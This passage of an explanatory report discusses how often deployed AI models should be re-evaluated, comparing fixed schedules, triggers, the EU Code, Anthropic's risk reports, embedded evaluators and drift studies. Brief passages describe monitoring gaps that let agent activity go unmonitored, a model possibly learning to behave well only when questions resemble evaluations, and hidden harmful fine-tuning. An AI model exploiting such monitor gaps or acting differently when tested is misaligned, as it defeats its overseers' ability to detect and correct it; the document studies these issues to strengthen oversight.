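Whether triggers shorten the average delay in finding harmful changes depends on the share they catch. Suppose harmful changes happen at random times and any full re-evaluation would find them. The average delay on a 26-week schedule is then 13 weeks. With triggers alone, suppose a share p of the changes leads to a test that finds the problem after r weeks, and the rest go unnoticed for L weeks, until something else reveals them. The average delay is then pr + (1 − p)L. If r is 2 and L is 52, triggers give a shorter average delay than the 26-week schedule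 only if they catch more than 78% of harmful changes. To beat a 13-week schedule, they would have to catch more than 91%.

These figures are invented. A company that usually discovers missed problems in less than a year would need to catch a smaller share. The invoice firm might well catch enough, since it controls the model, the computers it runs on and the people who use it. The retailer would have more trouble, because its provider can replace the model without telling it.

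## The case for combining the two, and for continuous assessment

A company that relies on triggers can also schedule full re-evaluations, so that it eventually finds the changes its triggers miss. Suppose again that triggers catch a share p of harmful changes, and that the resulting tests find these after r weeks. The rest go unnoticed until the next scheduled test, which is T/2 weeks away on average if those tests are T weeks apart. The average delay is therefore pr + (1 − p)T/2. If r is 2, T is 26 and triggers catch half of the harmful changes, the average delay is 7.5 weeks. It would be 13 weeks with the schedule alone, and 27 weeks with triggers alone if the changes they miss take a year to come to light.

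A company that uses both a schedule and triggers has to pay for more tests, but it no longer needs very good triggers. Even if the triggers caught nothing, the company would find problems as quickly as with the schedule alone. This holds only if the scheduled test goes ahead even when nobody has noticed a change, and the mixed policies now in use differ on this.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can choose to follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its safety chapter. The code applies to models, not to the products built on them, so the retailer has no duties under it, although the retailer's provider might.

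Under Measure 1.2, developers run light checks throughout a model's life at "trigger points", which they can define by time, the computation used in training or answering, the stage of development, who can use the model, or what the model has access to. A trigger point can therefore be a date, such as the first of every month. Developers must describe and justify their choice of trigger points in their safety frameworks. If the light checks, later monitoring or reports of serious incidents give cause for concern, they must investigate more widely or deeply, or carry out a full re-evaluation.

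In a full re-evaluation, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must make the whole decision afresh, but it can reuse any part of its previous assessment that is still appropriate, so it does not have to repeat every test.

Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. Developers might collect complaints from users, pay people who report flaws, or search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. These evaluators can find problems during the periods between the developer's own tests, and the developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators'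 findings by more than 30 business days.

Before releasing a model, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain in this report why the model's risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe because the model cannot work on its own for more than an hour. It would then have to list longer independent work as one of those conditions. The developer therefore writes some of its own triggers before it has a commercial reason to ignore them.

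Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access have changed materially or are about to, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
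- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- Other developments suggest that the old assessment is materially wrong, or evaluation methods have materially improved.

These grounds are broader than Google DeepMind's rule for later versions, which depends on changes to the model. An accident with a competitor's similar model, or a better way of testing for dangerous capabilities, could require a developer to re-evaluate its own model. If the developer is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the full re-evaluation before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem.

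Measure 7.6 also requires a developer to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, for every risk it has identified. To claim the last exemption, the developer must show, among other things, that the model scores no higher than the assessed model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk.

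The final Code is also less demanding about reviews of the safety framework itself. The second draft called for reports every six months, while the final Code has developers assess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is inadequate or they are not following it.

### A new tool in month two

Suppose a developer releases its most capable model and in month two gives it a tool for operating a web browser. Nothing else changes until month eight, when the developer lets the model use slightly more computation for each answer. The Code's requirements depend on whether the developer thinks the browser materially undermines its case for the model's safety.

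| Month | The developer considers the browser a material change | The developer considers the browser a minor change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full assessment and report before release | Full assessment and report before release |
| 2 | Full re-evaluation and new report before users get the browser | No new report, though a light check may be due |
| 6 | Nothing due | New report due, based on a full re-evaluation that includes the browser |
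| 8 | Six months since the last report, so a new one is due even if the extra computation is a minor change | New report due only if the extra computation is a material change |

If the developer wrongly dismisses the browser as minor, the six-month rule corrects the mistake, but by then users have had the browser for four months. The rule still applies because a model loses the exemption for unchanged models after any change to its capabilities, tendencies or access, whereas only a material change obliges the developer to update its report early. A small change can therefore escape the triggers and still lead to a full re-evaluation within six months, unless another exemption applies.

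The rule is much weaker if the developer doesn't know about a change. Suppose the developer doesn't add a browser or change the model, but in month four somebody publishes a way of prompting the model that makes it far more useful to attackers. The developer has to update its report if it hears about this. Otherwise, it will probably believe in month six that the model's capabilities haven't changed and claim the exemption, so the delay is no longer limited to six months.

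A strict regulator could argue that a model's capabilities have changed if people can now get it to do more, but the Code does not settle this. Light checks could also help if the developer runs some of them on fixed dates and keeps adding new attacks, which the Code allows but does not require.

The exemption avoids pointless work when a model really hasn't changed. A compromise would require developers to run a light check with up-to-date methods before claiming the exemption, to test their belief that nothing has changed.

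### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, even in quiet periods. This requirement is in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. Each report covers all the models available to the public on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. It also covers certain models that only Anthropic's staff use, if they could pose much greater risks than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic added the 30 days so that its staff could be thorough without having to include last-minute changes. This should reduce the kind of rush that led it to lengthen its old testing interval.

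Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. It must then publish within 30 days of that finding, regardless of when its staff started using the model.

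Both triggers depend on Anthropic's judgment of what is "significant", and both concern new or more dangerous models. A serious incident or a new attack on an old model doesn't by itself require a separate analysis. Under this policy, the browser from month two would normally appear in the next risk report, by month six at the latest, whether or not Anthropic considered it important. The policy is slower than the Code to respond to a material change in a model's tools, but it requires a report even when nothing seems to have happened. Anthropic covers legal requirements in separate documents, so the policy isn't a complete list of what would lead it to test a model again.

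A risk report is also not quite a full re-evaluation. It has to give the evidence for each model, including test results, and a new judgment on whether the benefits justify the risks. But the policy doesn't require new test results, so Anthropic could in principle base the new judgment on old ones. It can also analyse similar models as a group.

Each report must also describe any notable ways the company's safeguards differed from what it had said before. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the company's exchanges with contractors, and Anthropic downgraded a verdict from its February report, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company also raised one of its risk ratings from "very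 low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

These corrections are a good argument for requiring companies to revisit their earlier conclusions on a fixed date. Without that requirement, Anthropic might have repaired the filters and said nothing. The episode gives less reason to trust scheduled reports to find problems, because the downgraded verdict suggests that Anthropic wrote its February report without accounting for the filters being off at the time.

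A re-evaluation matters less if the company can carry on regardless of the result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current policy leaves the decision after each report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It keeps firm commitments to delay only for certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors in building a highly capable model. By contrast, a company that signs the EU Code agrees to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable, though the company itself judges whether they are.

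### Matching the interval to the rate of change

The Code and Anthropic's policy each set one reporting interval for a wide range of claims about a model. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed basing each claim's interval on how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's safety culture, security and procedures for approving releases once or twice a year. Training runs, new releases and incidents would each trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, such as the model's settings, its responses and how people use it, and would raise an alert if any of these moved outside agreed limits.

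The retailer could apply the same idea to its assistant by checking once a year that a named manager still has the authority to switch the assistant off, testing the refund system whenever the limit changes, and replaying its stored conversations every night.

A simple model shows why one interval suits these things badly. Suppose that changes arrive at random, λ times a year on average, that any change makes the last result out of date, and that reviews are T years apart. The share of the time during which the last result is out of date is

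1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

This depends only on λT, the average number of changes between reviews. If the retailer replaces the manager every two years on average and checks once a year, its information is out of date about 21% of the time. If the provider adjusts the assistant's settings once a week on average and the retailer checks them once a year, the retailer's information is out of date 98% of the time. A daily check would cut this to about 7%. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats every change as equally important. Brundage and colleagues recognise that the interval should also depend on how much a change could affect the risk and how uncertain the claim is.

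Many claims depend on several things that change at different speeds. For example, the claim that the assistant won't pay large refunds to strangers depends on the server's refund check, the version of the model and the messages that attackers send. A yearly inspection of the server can't keep the whole claim up to date. Brundage and colleagues would make a lead auditor responsible for combining the different kinds of evidence.

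They propose a "live" certificate, so that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. If a listed condition, such as the model version, changes materially, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. Information security and aviation already have similar arrangements. In aviation, an organisation that no longer meets the requirements because of a change has to seek an amendment to its approval. AI developers may update their systems far more often than aviation organisations make such changes, so auditors would have to avoid reacting to every adjustment.

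A live certificate would have helped with the provider's April update if the provider had announced the update or the monitoring had detected it. The model version would no longer have matched the one on the certificate, so the retailer would have known at once that its March result was in doubt. The certificate would not have helped with the question about medicine doses unless somebody had listed the shop's products among the conditions.

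### Evaluators who stay

Jacob Charnock and colleagues go further in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026. They want outside evaluators to work inside a developer's offices for the long term, with the same kind of access as employees who assess risks. The evaluators would focus on how the company uses its own models, checking whether its monitoring catches harmful actions by AI agents, whether agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models behave as intended.

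Companies often change these internal systems, so a review can start to go out of date as soon as the evaluators leave. Evaluators who stayed could examine changes as they happened, start work on an incident without first negotiating access, and check that fixes kept working. Charnock and colleagues would still have them publish a detailed report at least every three months and carry out targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. Their proposal therefore combines scheduled and triggered reviews, with evaluators continuing to work between them.

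Some other industries are already inspected continuously. US meat producers can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and the federal banking regulator keeps staff on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These cases show that permanent inspection is practical, but they are weaker evidence that it would work for AI, because meat inspectors have much clearer standards to apply than anyone has for the behaviour of AI agents.

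The best direct evidence comes from METR's three-week visit to Anthropic. The evaluator found that changing a single setting made the company's systems misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitoring ignored it. METR thought this would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The evaluator also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. These findings are strong evidence for letting evaluators inside, but they are much weaker evidence about how long evaluators should stay, because METR found both problems within three weeks.

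Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent team mainly because AI companies change their systems quickly. They do not compare a permanent team with the same people visiting every three months. They accept that the cost of a permanent team may be hard to justify where systems change slowly and periodic reviews are about as good, but they expect such cases to be uncommon.

Evidence from practice may come soon. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised independent evaluators similar access.

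Continuous assessment requires a lot of staff. Few organisations are qualified to do it, and a permanent team at one company may leave fewer people to test new models elsewhere. The developer has to vet the evaluators, give them secure computers and answer their questions. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that audits with continuous access and specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. Developers also worry about trade secrets, since an evaluator who works in their office for months will overhear things their contract doesn't cover. Employees may then say less or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see.

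The more serious risk is that evaluators lose their independence. They may go easy on people they work with every day, or on a company that could end the arrangement or offer them a job. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators, making them wait before they can join a company they have assessed, and having colleagues based elsewhere review their findings. All of these measures have drawbacks. Rotation in particular removes evaluators just as they have come to understand the company's systems, which was one of the main reasons for having them stay.

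Funding is a further problem. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to fund audits that rely on continuous monitoring over several years. Anthropic's announcement includes a narrower rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

### What each side would reject

Much of the disagreement is about who can be relied on to notice a change. People who favour fixed dates assume that a company will sometimes miss one. They would reject the Code's exemption for unchanged models, because it lets a company skip the test when the company itself believes nothing has changed. They would prefer Anthropic's regular reports but would want each one to include new tests.

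People who favour triggers trust companies to notice most changes that matter, or think scheduled re-evaluation wastes too much expert time. They would reject Anthropic's duty to report on models that have not changed in six months. They would also want a serious incident to trigger an analysis immediately, which Anthropic's policy does not require. They could accept most of the Code, but might see a full re-evaluation of a minor change in month six as the kind of paperwork the lobbying paper criticised.

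Brundage and colleagues' proposal conflicts with any rule that lets a result stand for a fixed period regardless of what changes, such as New York's law on hiring tools. A defender of that law could answer that employers and job applicants can easily check whether an audit is less than a year old. They would find it much harder to check a certificate with dozens of conditions, each with its own timetable.

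Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events, but only as a temporary measure where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible. They deny that such reviews give as much assurance as continuous assessment. Someone who cares most about independence could reply that evaluators who visit four times a year are more likely than permanent ones to publish an unwelcome finding. A permanent team would also have almost nothing to do at an organisation like the invoice firm, whose model, tools and users stay the same.

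## Does risk grow with time since the last evaluation?

The invoice firm has changed nothing since its last test, so its case for re-evaluating on fixed dates depends on whether risk grows with time alone. Airlines faced a similar question about aircraft parts in the 1960s, and they had recorded enough failures to answer it.

Airlines used to overhaul parts at fixed ages because they assumed older parts failed more often. In 1961 a joint task force of US aviation officials and airlines concluded that "reliability and overhaul time control are not necessarily directly associated topics". Tim Allen, a US Navy analyst, recounts this in Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*. As United Airlines lengthened the time between overhauls, it plotted how often its parts failed at each age. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United published the results in *Reliability-Centered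 Maintenance* (1978), a report sponsored by the US Department of Defense.

### How to read a failure curve

A failure curve shows the chance that an item fails in the next period, given that it has survived to a certain age. Let S(t) be the share of items that are still working at age t. The chance of failing in the next period, of length d, is

[S(t) − S(t + d)] / S(t).

Dividing by S(t) gives the failure rate among only the items still working at time t. Suppose an airline starts with 1,000 pumps, of which 100 fail in the first year and 90 in the second. Only 900 pumps were still working when the second year began, so the chance of failure is 10% in both years and the curve is flat.

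If the failure rate stays constant at λ per year, the probability that a pump survives for t years is S(t) = e^(−λt). The chance that a working pump fails in the next d years is then 1 − e^(−λd), which doesn't depend on t, so an old pump is no more likely to fail in that period than a new one. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) states that most equipment in buildings follows this pattern.

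A part wears out if its chance of failing rises with age. Suppose the probability that a part survives to t years is S(t) = e^(−(t/10)³). It then has a 0.1% chance of failing in its first year and, if it lasts nine years, a 24% chance of failing in its tenth. An airline that replaces this part after five years avoids the years when it is most likely to fail. If the airline replaces a part whose chance of failing doesn't change with age, it pays for a new one that is just as likely to fail as the old one.

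### What United Airlines found

Nowlan and Heap sorted United's items into six curves. The table shows the share of item types that followed each curve, and the results of two later studies. The figures come from WBDG, an online guide to designing and running buildings.

| Curve | Chance of failure as the item ages | United Airlines, 1968 | Broberg, 1973 | US Navy, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then low and level, then rising steeply | 4% | 3% | 3% |
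| B | Level or rising slowly, then rising steeply | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| C | Rising gradually, with no clear point of wear-out | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| D | Low when new, then rising quickly to a constant level | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| E | Level at every age | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| F | High at first, then level or rising very slowly | 68% | 66% | 29% |

Only 4% of United's item types followed curve A, the bathtub curve, which many engineers had assumed was typical. According to Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, a guide to the 1978 report, 89% of the item types had no wear-out zone (curves D, E and F), so an age limit could not make them more reliable. Only 6% had pronounced wear-out (curves A and B). Piston engines typically followed curve B, jet engines curve C and electronic equipment curve F.

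Simple items such as tyres and brake pads often wear out at a fairly predictable age. A complex item contains hundreds of parts that fail for different reasons at different ages, so its failures rarely cluster at one age. Overhauling it can also introduce new faults, because it has to be taken apart and reassembled. Nowlan and Heap concluded that a policy based only on age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate".

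The percentages count types of item, not failures. NASA and Zabawski (2018), in *Failure probability curves*, both treat them as shares of failures, but the two measures can be very different. Suppose an airline has 94 types of part that each fail once a year and six types that wear out and each fail 100 times a year. Only 6% of the types wear out, but they cause 600 of the 694 failures, or 86%, so ignoring wear-out because few types show it would be a serious mistake.

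### Later studies and their critics

Broberg's study of aircraft in Sweden came within four percentage points of United's figures on every curve. The Navy's 1982 study of surface ships found pronounced wear-out in 20% of item types and far fewer early failures. Allen's explanation is that seawater corrodes many of the parts, and that the Navy runs its equipment in before a ship enters service, so many early failures are never recorded. A part's failure curve therefore depends on its environment and on which failures are recorded.

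Allen's organisation, which plans maintenance for US submarines, began producing its own curves in 1998. Its engineers decided which repair records described real failures, worked out each component's age at failure, and fitted a straight line to the yearly failure rates. They classed a component as wearing out gradually only if its failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least 10% of the variation. Allen notes that at exactly 0.3 points a year, a failure rate of 10% would take 33 years to reach 20%.

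Most components did not meet this standard, so the Navy dropped many scheduled overhauls. For example, it had been replacing the hydraulic cylinders of the torpedo tubes on Trident submarines every 160 months. In the first cylinders an engineer examined, the failure rate did not rise with age, and routine pressure tests could find leaks before they mattered. Dropping the replacements avoided $2.3 million in costs. Allen calls this an avoided cost rather than a saving because the cylinders might still wear out at ages nobody has yet observed.

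The Navy's standard makes it easier to find no wear-out than to find some. If a component has only a few scattered failures on record, age will often explain little of the variation even if the component is wearing out. The engineers would then class it as not wearing out.

Ron Moore and Douglas Plucknette also point out in Reliabilityweb's *Questioning machine repair* that the published curves have no time scale, so "early" might mean a day for an electronic instrument and a year for a transformer. They add that few people know much about the databases behind the curves. They object to the common habit of calling curves D, E and F "random", since on curve F a new item is clearly more likely to fail than an older one.

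Zabawski points out that curve F looks just like curve A, the bathtub, until items have run long enough to wear out. Some of the 68% might therefore belong under curve A, if United replaced those parts before they wore out. Maintenance can also hide wear-out. A comparison of studies from several countries, published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that ageing was generally not a significant problem for active components in nuclear plants. It attributed this partly to preventive maintenance, including timely replacement. In such cases, a flat curve may be a result of maintenance rather than evidence that maintenance is unnecessary.

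These criticisms make the exact percentages doubtful, but they do not support the old assumption that equipment generally wears out. In all three studies in the table, at least 77% of item types showed no visible wear-out, even though the equipment and conditions differed.

### An overhaul renews a part, but a test renews only knowledge

Using a model does not change its weights. If the invoice firm keeps its software and settings fixed, its model should behave in its third year much as it did in its first. But the airlines' experience does not necessarily mean that scheduled tests of such a model are pointless.

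Scheduled re-evaluation can be useful even if a model's risk doesn't grow with time. An overhaul is meant to make a part less likely to fail, so it's wasted on a part that doesn't wear out. A re-evaluation doesn't change the model, but it can show whether something has already gone wrong. Similarly, testing a smoke alarm doesn't make it last longer, but it limits how long a family can sleep under a dead one. Nowlan and Heap also provided for scheduled inspections to find failures that a crew would not otherwise notice.

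Suppose that harmful changes to a deployed system arrive at random, once a year on average, and that nobody notices them without a test. The chance that at least one has occurred t years after the last test is

1 − e^(−t).

The chance that a harmful change has already happened since the last test is 22% after three months, 39% after six and 63% after twelve. The chance that a new one arrives in the coming week stays at about 1.9%, however long ago the last test was. Risk therefore grows with time only in the sense that the system is more likely to have gone wrong already.

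A constant failure rate is therefore no reason to reject fixed evaluation dates if failures stay hidden, but it does weaken the case for them if people notice most failures anyway. If the retailer's customers complain at once about half of the harmful changes, and the retailer fixes those, only the other half can accumulate unnoticed. The chance that a hidden harmful change is present after six months then falls from 39% to 22%.

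The rate of harmful changes also has to be above zero. The invoice firm's rate might be one in twenty years, which gives a 5% chance of a harmful change after a full year, and its clerks would probably notice many of those changes. The retailer's assistant depends on the provider's model, a content filter, several tools and a changing group of customers. If these change independently, their rates add up, so five parts that each change harmfully once every five years give the assistant a rate of one harmful change a year.

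Passing a test restores confidence only to the extent that the test can detect problems. Suppose there is a 63% chance that something has gone wrong, and the retailer runs a test that catches four in five harmful changes and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that something is wrong falls to 26%. Repeating the same test might not reduce it much further, because the test may be unable to detect a problem it missed the first time.

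An experiment on small models shows how repeated tests can miss a problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took a model that reasons before it answers and trained it on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the model's behaviour grew steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. A company that always tested with reasoning on could have repeated its test every month and found nothing, even if its customers were using the model with reasoning off to save money.

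### How often deployed models change

The figure of one harmful change a year is invented, but researchers have measured how often models change, whether harmfully or not. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to customers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint a very short prompt and recorded the model's probabilities for various next words or word fragments. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggested that the provider had changed the model or the software or hardware that ran it.

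The researchers found 36 suspected changes at six of the providers in about 31 years of combined tracking, or 1.2 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 0.8 at one provider to 2.2 at another. The method works only on endpoints that reveal these probabilities, so other services may change more or less often.

This is close to the invented rate, but it counts every change the method detected, and many of them were probably harmless. If one in ten was harmful, the chance of at least one harmful change in a year would be about 11%; if one in a hundred was, about 1%. Chauvin and colleagues did not try to measure this share. Their count also leaves out new methods of attack and changes on the customer's side, such as the retailer's decision to let its assistant read attachments.

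Changes to a deployed model can go unnoticed for some time, even by the company that runs it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts how faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's responses worse in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. They reduced the quality of its answers and did not necessarily make it more dangerous, but they were what engineers call hidden failures.

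The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and it became less willing to answer sensitive questions, but it got better at questions that required it to combine several facts. GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the prime number task.

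Chen and colleagues compared two versions of a model, so their results do not show that either version got worse with age. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT month by month and found that it changed mainly between March and April and between June and July, with stable results in between. Its score on one reading test fell from 58% to 48% in the first of these changes. This pattern suggests that new versions caused the changes, since deterioration with age would have lowered the scores gradually. An old test result is less reliable for a company that uses a model because the model may have changed abruptly since the test.

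### An audit repeated after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) is the most direct test of how long an evaluation result lasts. Facchini had language models act as venture capital investors. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Some founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and others had attended less famous universities in the same countries. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, making 248,400 requests over 13 months.

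A year after the first round, only one of the four models was still available under its original name. Providers had retired two, and the company hosting the third no longer offered it in the way Facchini had used it. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-4.1, was available under a name that includes a date and is supposed to always refer to the same version. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts as before.

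The results had changed. In 2025 the model gave more money to founders from elite universities, with an effect size of 0.47 (the difference between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations). A year later the effect was 0.37. The effect favoring founders with French names over those with white American names fell from 0.30 to zero. If nothing had changed, an overall difference this large across the nine effects Facchini measured would arise by chance in about one in 200 audits (p = 0.005).

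A model gives different answers each time, so researchers need to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan recommends comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Facchini's third round served a similar purpose. Over those five weeks, gpt-4.1's preference for elite universities moved only from 0.37 to 0.38. For four of the nine effects, the change over the year was at least four times the change over the five weeks. For three others, the two changes were similar, so the change over the year may be only ordinary variation.

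The evidence is weaker than the number of requests suggests. The result comes from one model doing one task, and under a stricter test that accounts for the study using only 36 founder names, no single effect changed significantly. Facchini formed the hypothesis after seeing the first two rounds of data. The 2025 records also do not show which model answered, so OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model, or another model may have answered under the same name.

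The audit does not clearly support the idea that results go out of date at a steady pace. Three measurements of gpt-4.1 are too few to distinguish a gradual change from a single sudden one. Claude Fable 5.1, which Facchini added in the second round, moved from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, more than gpt-4.1 moved on the same measure in a year. Facchini repeated each model only once and cannot say whether this change was real. Even so, it would be hard to choose one re-evaluation interval that suited both models.

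How long a result stays valid also depends on how precise it is. Models favoured founders from elite universities in all sixteen runs, across five providers and several generations of model, but the size of that preference varied. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded these founders about 7 percentage points more often than others, while its successor did so 33 points more often. Among the founders who were funded, the gap in amounts shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

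Facchini also read the providers' public documents and terms of use. OpenAI and Mistral said they normally give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and Anthropic promised 60 days. Google set no minimum notice for its stable versions. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave about three months instead of six. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. New York's rule for hiring tools lets an employer rely on an audit for a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

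Facchini concludes that auditors should repeat their work when a model changes rather than at fixed intervals, and that regulators should make providers announce such changes. This advice suits the retired models, whose replacement was a clear event, but it suits gpt-4.1 less well because that model kept its name and OpenAI documented no dated change that could explain the new results. A company waiting for an announcement would have kept relying on the 2025 audit, whereas a test after six or twelve months might have found the difference. Facchini partly allows for this by advising companies to check their models continuously.

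### The weeks after a release

Curve F was by far the most common among United's item types, and there are reasons to expect a similar curve after an AI model is released, because users try things that the testers didn't think of, attackers have a new target, and the developer fixes the faults that are found. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* describes this pattern in aircraft software, where failures rise with each release and then decline. Engineers hope that each new cycle of problems will be milder than the last.

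One comparison hints that a model's behaviour may be less settled soon after release. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 in long conversations in October 2025 and compared the results with tests from mid-August, shortly after the model's launch. The balance between its helpful and harmful behaviour had reversed, although both tests used the same model name. The older GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds, which makes it less likely that a difference in the testing caused the change. But the comparison covers only one new model and one old one, and a failure curve for AI would require comparable records of the faults found after many releases.

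Early failures in AI models would also have a different cause from those in aircraft parts. Some aircraft parts are badly made or installed, and these fail first, leaving the sound ones in service. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so any flaw is in all of them from the first day. The risk falls after release only if the developer finds and fixes flaws faster than attackers find and use them. A widely known flaw that remains unfixed is more dangerous in the sixth month than in the first.

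If risk is highest just after a release, evenly spaced tests are a poor choice. Suppose harmful problems appear at a rate of four a year for the first three months and one a year after that. With a test every three months, the chance that at least one problem appears before the first test is 63%, compared with 22% in each later quarter. To keep the chance at 22% between tests, the company would have to test about every three weeks for the first three months and every three months afterwards.

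The evaluation schedule would also have to restart with each new version. The alias "deepseek-chat" moved to a new release about every two months. Facchini gives a similar example from Google, which released gemini-3.7-flash in August 2026 and began sending requests for it to a newer model eight weeks later. A customer relying on either name might rarely stay on one version long enough to reach the lower-risk part of the curve.

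New versions and repairs can cause problems, much as an overhaul can damage a machine that was running well. A re-evaluation avoids this as long as it only tests the model. If the developer then retrains the model to fix what the test found, the result is a new version with its own early risks.

### What could make the curve rise

A deployed model's weights don't wear out, but its risk could still rise with age if its surroundings become more hostile. The Navy's parts wore out more often partly because they worked in seawater. A public chatbot faces people who share attack methods and build on each other's work. If new attacks arrive at a steady rate, the curve stays flat and the earlier calculation applies. If each attack makes the next easier to find, the curve rises, and a company should test more often as the model ages unless it keeps strengthening its safeguards.

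Providers replace commercial models so quickly that nobody is likely to observe this for long in a single one. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-4.1, which lasted longest of the four models in Facchini's first round, in January 2027, 21 months after its release. Models with published weights are better for studying this, because anyone with a copy can keep using it for as long as they like.

Repeated training can also make a model less safe. Kaplan reviews experiments in which further training on entirely harmless data weakened a model's earlier safety training. If the retailer trained its own copy of a model on new customer conversations every month, small losses could add up. Each version might differ little from the last but more and more from the one the retailer tested. The amount of training since that test would then be a better measure of age than the number of months, just as airlines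 measure the age of some parts in flights.

Continual learning would make this routine. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with suspicious requests. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many are. If the assistant learns from what satisfies its users, it may gradually learn that people who object are usually honest, and so refuse less often. This can happen without an attacker, and no single update stands out.

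This would produce real wear-out. Suppose the assistant refuses 99% of dangerous requests when evaluators test it, the developer considers anything below 95% unsafe, and ordinary use lowers the refusal rate by about half a percentage point a month. The assistant would be very unlikely to fall below 95% in the first month or two, but it would probably have done so by the eighth or ninth. Its failure curve would start close to zero and climb steeply, and a fixed limit on the time between tests would be justified for the same reason as an age limit for tyres.

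A model that learned from every conversation would also learn from its tests. Frequent testing might therefore teach it to behave well when a question looked like part of an evaluation, without changing how it behaved the rest of the time. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a separate copy and then discarding it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests measuring how much a model has changed since its last evaluation, and re-evaluating it automatically when the change passes a limit. A heavily used assistant might reach that limit in a week and a rarely used one in a year, so the same schedule would test the first too rarely and the second too often. Nobody yet has a mature way to set the limit, because the size of a change in the weights doesn't reliably predict how much the model's behaviour will change.

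## Does trouble give enough warning?

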